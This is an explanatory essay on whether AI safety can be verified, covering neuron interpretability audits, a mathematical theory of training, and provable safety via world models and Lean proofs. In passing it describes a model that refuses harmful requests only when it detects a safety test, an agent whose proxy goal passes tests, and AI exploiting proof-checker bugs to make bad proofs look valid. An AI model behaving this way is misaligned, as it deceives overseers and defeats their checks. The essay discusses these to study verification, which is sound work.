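His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, while keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done this most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have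 one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has a neuron for each. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can happen, but not how often it does in a real network.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The difference from superposition matters for safety because an investigator who knows one of a neuron's meanings knows roughly where to look for the others if they developed from each other, but not if they are unrelated.

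### What counts as an understood neuron

Cammarata's headline figure refers to neuron poles. A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or a negative activation, and a pole is one of these two signs (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Each pole can have its own job. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The share of neurons in which both poles have one main job would be lower, at about 81% if the two poles were independent.

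Many readers set the 90% beside a figure of 1.7% from 2023, but the two numbers come from different models and different standards:

| Audit | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation captures over half the variance in the neuron's activation | 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | The pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

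GPT-4 wrote the explanations for the 2023 audit. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an explanation had to account for more than half of the variation in how strongly the neuron activates. This is harder than giving the neuron a sensible name. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. "The *Titanic*" fairly describes what the neuron mainly responds to but is a poor guide to its weak activations, so such a neuron could pass the new standard and fail the 2023 one.

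Better tools also explain some of the rise. One tool had made the *Titanic* neuron appear to have unrelated functions because it looked only at the preceding text, and so missed that the neuron often detects that "boat" comes next. Both audits at least examined the same model, GPT-2 XL, and with a sample of 500, chance would shift the 70% by only about 4 points either way. But these numbers don't show how much of the increase comes from better understanding and how much from the easier standard. In *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, thezvi also objects to the comparison. Cammarata puts little weight on a single score, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

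Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports harder tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of the model's neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions the specific subject a neuron responds to, such as the *Titanic*.

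The more demanding test is a version of the one critics wanted for sparse autoencoders. The researchers switched a neuron off, substituted the activations its description predicted, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. For strong activations, they recovered 73% of what a replacement could restore. Few people would have expected this much from individual neurons a year earlier, but a 27% shortfall is far too large for a safety guarantee. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

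Some researchers concentrate on strong activations because weak ones seem to contribute little to the model's performance. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But average loss is a poor measure of rare behaviour, so the weak activations could still matter in unusual situations.

### Does understanding compound?

Cammarata's most important claim about timing is that a network gets easier to understand as more of it is explained. He compares it to a crossword, where each answer limits what the neighbouring answers can be. An unfamiliar neuron is easier to explain when its neighbours are familiar, because they show what activates it and what it activates. Larger models also have more specialised neurons, which are easier to recognise. If he is right, scale helps researchers more than it hurts them, and mapping a whole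 network might be easier than searching it for one worrying part.

He would therefore map first and look for deception later. He suspects that "deception" is a rough name for many smaller mechanisms whose details nobody will guess in advance. He says the final step of his argument, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, is highly speculative.

Describing some neurons may make the neurons connected to them easier to describe, just as each answer in a crossword helps with the answers that cross it. Mistakes can spread in the same way, so a plausible but slightly wrong description of one neuron could mislead researchers about every neuron connected to it. Researchers could test whether earlier descriptions help by checking whether new ones predict activations better, and take less work to write, once the surrounding neurons have been described.

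Even if every neuron description is correct, there may be too many for people to read. inneratom-ai repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models to measure how many neurons each model must keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the model with 270 million weights to 21.5% in the model with 27 billion. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per description, a person would need about 800 hours to read the explanation of a single token in the largest model, so in practice AI agents would have to do most of the reading.

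### What neurons do together

Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His most serious objection is that naming single neurons doesn't reveal what combinations of them do. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world, but only when it activates together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still not discover the plan.

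One neuron might detect requests about weapons, and another might detect signs of a safety test. A well-behaved model could have both neurons, but so could a model that refuses such requests only when it recognises a test. The two models would differ only in how later layers combine the neurons' outputs. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

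Researchers wouldn't have to check every pair of neurons, because the weights show which neurons influence which, and most combinations probably do nothing interesting. Cammarata wants to study circuits as well as neurons, and clear neuron labels should make circuits easier to read. This argument is good for a mechanism that uses a handful of neurons strongly, but much weaker for one spread across thousands, each with a small effect that looks harmless.

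Work at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model state a fact wrongly usually required changing many neurons, so even simple facts depend on combinations of neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow what they did together, but nobody has shown this for a model's plans.

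Reactions to Cammarata's essay varied much more than the evidence did. Some OpenAI employees called it a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers thought it was only fine. thezvi considers it important but thinks the excitement was excessive. Yudkowsky responded with a sceptical parable, and thezvi thinks the essay made Yudkowsky only slightly less pessimistic.

Readable neurons would be useful for Amodei's scan if they help people catch problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that such neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in altered models. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

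## The case that a mathematical theory of deep learning is emerging

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues from American universities and research institutes argued that a mathematical theory of training is taking shape, and proposed calling it learning mechanics. They want to work forwards from the training process, whereas interpretability researchers work backwards from a trained network. During training, gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, much as forces move an object through physical space. Simon and colleagues hope to describe this process in the way a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and pressure, without following any single molecule.

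They don't claim to have this theory yet, but they think five kinds of result already look like parts of one.

### Five lines of evidence

Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network is an ordinary network without the step that makes each neuron's response nonlinear, such as replacing negative results with zero. The smallest example has two weights in a row, a and b, and must learn to multiply its input by s. If both weights start out small and equal, their product u changes during training according to

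du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. This takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns a pattern twice as strong in about half the time. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that a large linear network, given suitable starting weights, behaves like many independent copies of this equation. It therefore learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Similarly, nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first.

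Theorists also study networks of infinite width, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for an unlimited number of molecules. They found that a wide network can learn in two different ways, depending on how its output is scaled. In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. Its weights grew and clustered around those of the three neurons when its output was scaled down, but barely moved when the output was scaled up, although the loss still fell. So a network can improve at a task without developing new features, which matters to anyone who hopes to find features inside it.

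Some quantities follow simple laws that researchers first found by measurement. One is sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. When researchers use the whole dataset for every training step, with step size η, the sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays near there. In a valley where the loss is ½hw², the sharpness is h and each step multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηh, so the weight overshoots the bottom by more each time if h is above 2/η. Theorists can now explain why training doesn't then diverge. The overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

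Researchers have also made progress with hyperparameters, the settings, such as width and step size, that people choose before training. The best example is the maximal update parameterization, a rule for reusing a small network's step size in a large one.

Finally, different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Vision and language models also represent things more similarly as they improve, although this finding depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. If the finding is right, more of what researchers learn about one model would apply to the next, which would ease Wiblin's worry that they only understand last year's model.

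### Predicting the loss

Scaling laws, which developers use to forecast a large model's loss, are probably the most useful of these results so far. A common form is

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the final loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. L₀ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate the constants from small models.

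Liu and Gore propose in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that both exponents are 1/3. If so, the formula predicts that making both the model and its training text eight times larger would halve the avoidable loss, the part above L₀. This would take 64 times as much computing power, because training requires roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. Liu and Gore find that the prediction agrees well with the losses of DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

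Forecasting from a fitted curve is easier than knowing why the curve has that shape. A theory should be able to derive the curve's exponents before anyone trains a model, but Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably do so in realistic settings. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary by a researcher in this area, argues that a theory that predicted an exponent would probably have the right concepts, because that single number depends on the data, the architecture and the training method.

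The most impressive attempt so far is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from two properties of text. The next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the avoidable uncertainty after n tokens shrinks like n^−γ. The correlation between two tokens n places apart also weakens, like n^−β. In a training text of P tokens, random noise in these correlations is about 1/√P, and a model can't learn from a correlation weaker than the noise. It can therefore make use of about P^(1/2β) preceding tokens. Putting this length into the first formula gives

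avoidable loss ∝ P^(−γ/2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values of γ (0.325) and β (0.88) give an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35% of the avoidable loss for the stories and 28% for Wikipedia. The losses of small language models trained from scratch on each collection fell at about the predicted rates.

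Nobody had done this for real text before. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to train models to measure γ, so they didn't make the prediction entirely in advance. Their models also used only a few tens of preceding tokens, while the largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. They say it is an open question whether the theory still works at that scale.

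Liu and Gore instead think the exponent for data is about 1/3 for a wide range of texts, because it comes from the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. Ten times as much text would then cut the part of the loss that depends on data by 54%. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) supports them by finding that two common training methods follow different paths but reach the same 1/3 when researchers tune each one well. But *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists experiments in which the exponents changed with the architecture or the training method.

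Each theory could be right about a different situation. Cagnetta and colleagues study models trained for as long as is useful on too little text, while Liu and Gore study models trained in a single pass through plentiful text. Existing data also make it hard to refute either theory. Chinchilla's developers reported an exponent of 0.28 for data, and a later team that refitted the same results got 0.37. A theory that predicts 1/3 fits both estimates fairly well, but many other theories would too.

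### Tuning a large network on a small one

Developers can't afford to try twenty step sizes on their largest model, so they would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it. With the usual settings, however, the best step size falls as a network gets wider. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, corrects for this by keeping the best step size roughly the same across widths.

Consider a neuron with C inputs, each of size about 1. Its starting weights are random and of size about 1/√C. The products of weights and inputs have random signs and mostly cancel out, so the neuron's total is about 1 whatever its width. A training step then changes each weight by about η (this is true of Adam, the most popular training method). These changes are not random, because training matches the sign of each one to the input it multiplies. They add up instead of cancelling, and the neuron's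 total moves by about ηC. With the same step size, a network twice as wide would change its activations twice as much. μP therefore divides the step size by the increase in width:

η = η_base/m

where m is how many times wider the large network is. If 0.01 works best at a width of 256, a developer would use about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192. Each step then changes the activations by about the same amount in both networks, so the best base value should be about the same too.

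This rule came from the theory of infinitely wide networks, and developers seem to use it. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open language models trained with variants of it, and points to signs that Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok-2 were trained with something similar.

Kosson and colleagues also found that the usual explanation for why μP works is mostly wrong. When they trained language models of different widths, μP's assumption about how changes to the weights line up with the inputs held only briefly, at the start. After that, the advantage of extra width disappeared, and μP's smaller steps would have made the wide networks learn too slowly. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, kept learning consistent across widths. One version of it makes each update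 the same size relative to the weights at every width, which gradually cancels μP's correction. μP mainly helps by making wide networks take smaller steps early in training, and the researchers got most of the same benefit by raising the step size more slowly at the beginning.

So this theory's best practical success depends partly on something the theory left out. That is common in engineering and does little harm when the worst outcome is a wasted training run. It would be more worrying in a safety argument, because a rule that works for an unknown reason can stop working without warning. The mathematics is also at an early stage. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) contains the first proof that the best step size approaches a fixed value as a network gets wider, but the proof covers only linear networks. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance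 of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), nobody has yet proved this for networks in general.

### Singular learning theory

A second group of theorists hopes to reach the same goal with singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory starts from the fact that a network can compute exactly the same function with many different settings of its weights.

In a network with two weights, u and v, the settings whose loss is below some small number ε fill a region of the plane. If the loss is u² + v², the region is a disc with an area proportional to ε. If the loss is (u + v)², only the sum matters, and the region is a long strip with an area proportional to √ε. The local learning coefficient, λ, is the exponent of ε in this area, or in the corresponding volume when there are more weights. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. Both networks have two weights,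 but λ is lower for the second because the data constrain only one combination of them. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that its weights can be specified less precisely.

For an idealised learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, Watanabe showed that the preferred solution has the lowest value of approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 50. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 7,100 examples, and then switches. This suggests that learning should go through stages, with sudden changes from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. When two solutions fit equally well, the lower λ wins. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies this to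 grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They trained one to find cheese in a small grid. In about a third of the training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up or left at random. Later it headed reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese. At each change its performance improved sharply and its estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts.

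The middle stage is relevant to safety because an agent at that stage would pass any test with the cheese in the corner, and a tester might conclude that it was looking for cheese. But the agent's score also changed at each transition, so the experiment is better evidence for the theory than for the claim that λ can detect something tests would miss. Real training also isn't Bayesian, and the link between real training and Bayesian learning remains a conjecture that researchers have checked mostly in small systems.

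Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tried to connect the theory to a known circuit in a real language model. They identified which components Pythia-1B uses to match brackets by switching components off and observing the effect. They then measured how steeply the loss rises around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's steepness correlated with changes in its importance (median 0.51), but largely because both followed a trend across the whole model. Some finer measures distinguished one component from another. For now, measurements of this kind are better at detecting when a model is changing than at identifying what it is learning.

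Ji and colleagues also found that, in models of this size, the standard way to estimate λ moves each weight by several times its own magnitude, so it measures networks that no longer make the same predictions. If researchers keep the weights close enough to their original values to prevent this, the estimate contains almost no information about the network.

### What an average leaves out

Simon and colleagues hope to give safety work a foundation, but they prefer accurate predictions about averages to guarantees about the worst case, which makes their results hard to use for verification.

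Suppose a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon in one conversation in a million, and that its loss is 5 higher on each of those conversations. The average loss rises by 0.000005, which is far too small to notice in a scaling law. If people have 100 million conversations with the model every day, it gives out the instructions 100 times.

The average loss limits how common high losses can be, but only loosely. Because loss is never negative, the share of inputs with a loss of at least t can't exceed the average loss divided by t. With an average loss of 2, as many as a fifth of all inputs could have a loss of 10. Loss is also the wrong measure for claims that depend on what the text means, since a model that predicts a correct recipe for nerve gas word for word has a very low loss on that recipe.

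It is still reasonable for theorists to prefer studying average behavior. Earlier theorists wanted worst-case guarantees, but experiments by Zhang and colleagues with random labels showed that those guarantees could explain little about large networks. Theory is still no closer to what safety requires, however. Nguyen points out that theory often can't specify in advance when a network will stay reliable. There isn't even a dependable general way to tell whether an input is unlike the training data.

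A reader of *Quick Paper Review*, a critical LessWrong post about the paper, commented that almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, whatever its molecules are like, but that whether a piece of metal will crack can depend on the details of that piece. Average loss is more like the behaviour of a gas, and I expect a hidden tendency to deceive to be more like a crack.

Learning mechanics could still help a verifier indirectly. Interpretability researchers assume that features are directions in a network's activations, that circuits are located in particular parts of the network, and that few features matter on any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold, and so what an audit based on them would miss. Some theoretical work already helps researchers trace a model's behaviour back to training examples. Simon and colleagues also want to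 specify where their theory fails, which a verifier needs to know as much as the predictions. The history of μP suggests that finding these limits will be difficult, since developers had relied on it for several years before Kosson and colleagues showed how early in training its main assumption fails.

### The sceptics and the next ten years

Researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, and many have given up. Simon and colleagues reply that the field is now much larger, that experiments are quick and cheap, and that much of what needs explaining appeared only recently, with large networks. Like LeCun, they point out that steam engines and aeroplanes were built before there were theories to explain them, and they add that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop. A theory that takes that long may not be ready before very capable systems are.

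They agree that a full account of large language models will take a long time. Until then, they hope for local theories of specific aspects, such as how to set the step size. They respond to the claim that the secret of deep learning lies in the data by saying that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning.

*Quick Paper Review* says there will probably be some theory, but doubts that it will be broad or useful. Most work in the field so far has explained facts that people already knew. μP is the main exception, though the reviewer points out that one can also derive it by experiment or from a toy model. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models. That is hard to reconcile with the signs of μP in commercial models, unless those engineers regard it as a rule of thumb rather than theory. The reviewer argues more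 convincingly that learning mechanics can't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing a particular network, because it doesn't try to find the algorithm inside.

Theorists now have sophisticated mathematics for the learning process but have had great trouble connecting it to the most advanced models. The reader who compared networks to metals instead takes this as evidence that the missing explanation lies in the data. The reviewer replies that the theory of 2016 was also sophisticated and also failed to connect, so the newer failure is weak evidence. The much simpler toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive, because they led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production.

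Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, or by about 2036. These include predicting the exponents of scaling laws, defining a feature precisely and finding out whether networks prefer simple functions. Amodei's latest date for a reliable scan was 2035, so the two programmes could finish at about the same time. But the list doesn't include bounding the frequency of a rare, harmful behaviour, so researchers could solve all ten problems and still need another method to verify a safety claim.

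Another objection is that AI might understand itself before people do, making the human effort look pointless. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs will more likely come from experts working with AI than from AI alone. The reviewer finds this their weakest reply, mainly because the reviewer doubts that current theory is useful. They also offer little evidence for their forecast about experts. Their remaining argument is that, whoever makes the discoveries, people will have to oversee AI systems unless they are willing to let the systems oversee themselves, and a theory that humans can follow would give them somewhere to start.

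## The case for building AI systems that can be proved safe

Some researchers want to establish safety without having to explain a trained network. They would either leave the network opaque and prove something about the system around it, or replace it with a design that people can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this view.

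"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that an AI system come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. If nobody can find a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm would also count.

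The approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof of any length, so people could accept a proof from an AI system they neither understand nor trust. They would still have to understand the specification and the world model.

### An insulin pump

Suppose a neural network sets how much insulin a pump gives to someone with diabetes, and nobody can explain how it arrives at the dose. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar enough to cause a seizure. The specification is that blood sugar never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre, a common threshold for low blood sugar.

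In a simple world model, G is the current blood sugar and A is the insulin, in units, that the pump has delivered but that hasn't acted yet. Each unit lowers blood sugar by at most S = 40 as it acts, and nothing else lowers it. Food can raise it by any amount at any time. Before each dose u, a small piece of ordinary software checks whether

G − S(A + u) ≥ 70

and blocks the dose if not. With blood sugar at 180 and one unit still to act, this gate allows at most 1.75 units.

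The proof tracks Q = G − SA, the level blood sugar would reach if all the remaining insulin acted at full strength and the person ate nothing. As insulin acts, G falls by no more than SA does, so Q can't fall. Food only raises Q. A dose lowers Q, but the gate allows it only if Q stays at 70 or above. So if Q starts at 70 or above, it stays there, and so does blood sugar, which is never lower than Q.

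The proof holds whether the neural network is excellent, random or malicious, as long as the network can affect the patient only through the gate. This condition is easy to meet for a pump but much harder to meet for a system that talks to people and writes software.

The rest is assumed, including the sensor's accuracy. If the sensor reads 180 when the true level is 150, the gate still allows 1.75 units, and blood sugar could fall to 40. An engineer could subtract the largest plausible sensor error from every reading, but this would make doses smaller. Exercise is harder to account for because it both lowers blood sugar directly and makes insulin more effective.

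The specification also has a gap, because a pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy it and could kill a patient who depends on the pump. An upper limit on blood sugar would rule this out, but then the world model would have to limit how much the patient eats. The assumption that the patient might eat any meal, which made the first proof easy, would make it impossible to prove that blood sugar stays below the limit.

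Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for combining a proof with doubts about the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A pump that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. Even with a better proof, the formula would guarantee only about 90% reliability for the year if ε is one in a million, and reaching 99.9%, the figure Nanda uses for high reliability, would require an ε of about one in a hundred million.

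### From a pump to a general assistant

An obvious objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough to prove that an AI system with wider powers than the pump is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also reply that the model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do, as the pump's model does with meals. The proof must then cover every case. But if the model assumes that a chatbot's users might do anything with its answers, hardly any useful answer can be proved harmless.

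They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but such a model might be another opaque network, and researchers would then have the same problem understanding it as they have with the AI system. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to give up some accuracy to be readable.

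Their best reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so they are much easier to challenge. For example, a doctor who knows nothing about neural networks can object that S = 40 is too low for a patient who runs marathons.

### What ARIA tried and what it changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose web page gives a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a much more elaborate version of the pump's gate.

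In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

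It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids. Instead it is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android phones. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* (2026), writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme therefore now concentrates on making society more resilient.

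This retreats from the original question. A proof that a firewall has no exploitable bugs would help protect a water company from an AI attacker, but it wouldn't show that any AI system is safe to deploy. The programme hasn't completely abandoned that aim, since Ammann still describes systems in which the certificate covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. In the insulin pump, the monitor might detect that blood sugar is falling faster than the model allows, and the backup would stop delivery and sound an alarm.

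One of the programme's early teams interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of how its supply chains operate, which is the kind of work that has to be done before anything can be proved.

### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that trying to prove AI systems safe will fail, at least in the near term, because proofs apply to symbols and nobody has a comparable proof about any machine in the physical world. Engineers verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the code wouldn't make it fail, but they didn't try to prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate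 from about 50% to about 40%.

His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, someone would have to predict what any sequence might do in a human body. The body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting conditions. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. The machine being used must also match the one described in the proof. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot check this, and Ammann also lists it as an unsolved problem.

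One commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues had made, which was for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A machine can check each order against a list, and proving that it never makes a listed sequence doesn't require simulating the human body. The commenter is right, and such a machine would be worth having, but the list offers little protection against a new pathogen designed by a very capable AI system.

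Steve Omohundro, who had proposed proofs of this kind with Max Tegmark, answered Dickson in the comments. He said engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. The pump's gate is a small example. He also argued that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter objected that nobody could work out from those laws how water freezes under pressure without measuring it first. Complete laws are of little use to a verifier who can't calculate with them, so in practice engineers use measured approximations, each of which adds to ε.

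A third commenter pointed out that some safety requirements are hard to state, even when they don't involve physics. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the programmer would need to know about a bug in someone else's database before stating the requirement that the program never triggers it with a series of innocent-looking requests. The only good answer in the replies to Dickson is to restrict what the program can reach.

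### Was writing proofs the bottleneck?

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and they were right. He predicted that this ability would lead to a flood of safety applications.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to put it into a form a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,500 theorems in the finished proof.

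Formalizing smaller results takes far fewer resources. Anthropic researchers needed only three personal subscriptions and three days to formalize a well-known theorem about sums of three primes. On a larger scale, Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents at the startup Axiom Math converted the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work, into about 16 million checked lines.

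So proofs are now far easier to produce than when Dalrymple and colleagues described them as a very heavy burden. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving. He doubted that it would help much with modelling and specification, and the Fermat proof needed no model of the physical world because it is about whole numbers. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people suggested priorities for the project but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm that this line matches Fermat's claim, but nobody has written a comparable statement defining "harmless advice".

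An error in that line would also be more serious than an error anywhere else. The agents wrote several false intermediate statements, which other agents caught. If they had missed one, Lean would still have rejected any final proof that depended on it, because every statement needs its own proof. But if the top line had expressed a different theorem from the intended one, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of that theorem.

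Even in mathematics, people can misjudge what a computer has checked. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found the Lean proof didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably did little harm.

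The review of OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between particles, is a more encouraging example. Five physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem, and said they were satisfied about two weeks after OpenAI announced the result. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Guaranteed safe AI is supposed to work this way, with people checking the statement and a computer checking the proof. It helped that experts had agreed on an official statement of the problem long before.

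The checker can also be wrong. In September 2026 a security company found a bug in Lean that made it accept a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that when a program tried to read one character far past the end of a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty answer, while its compiled code returned the whole text. The two answers contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

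The bug was outside Lean's core checker and affected only proofs that rely on the compiler. Lean lists that reliance among a proof's assumptions, and its developers fixed the bug within five days. Anthropic's proof doesn't rely on the compiler, and two independent programs also checked it. A safety certificate would need the same precautions, especially if the AI system that wrote it might benefit from finding a bug. Rute (2025) warned other Lean users that AI can exploit quirks of the language to make a bad proof look believable, although this had been rare. Several independent checkers can still make an undetected error in a proof very unlikely, but no comparable safeguard exists for specifications.

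### Writing down what counts as harm

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers from universities and industry, found no definition of safety that all the participants used. They agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill could injure a frail person at home. The report treats designing a language for stating safety requirements that depend on context as an open research problem.

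Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, so verifying this requirement takes an extremely detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. But then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Interpretability researchers don't have one, and building provably safe systems was supposed to avoid the need for it.

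Researchers could use a simpler measure as a proxy for harm, such as whether the advice matches official medical guidance. But a more capable system will be better at finding answers that pass such a test and still do damage. Researchers can also try to learn a specification from people's choices, but different sets of preferences often fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. The learned specification is also usually another neural network that nobody can read.

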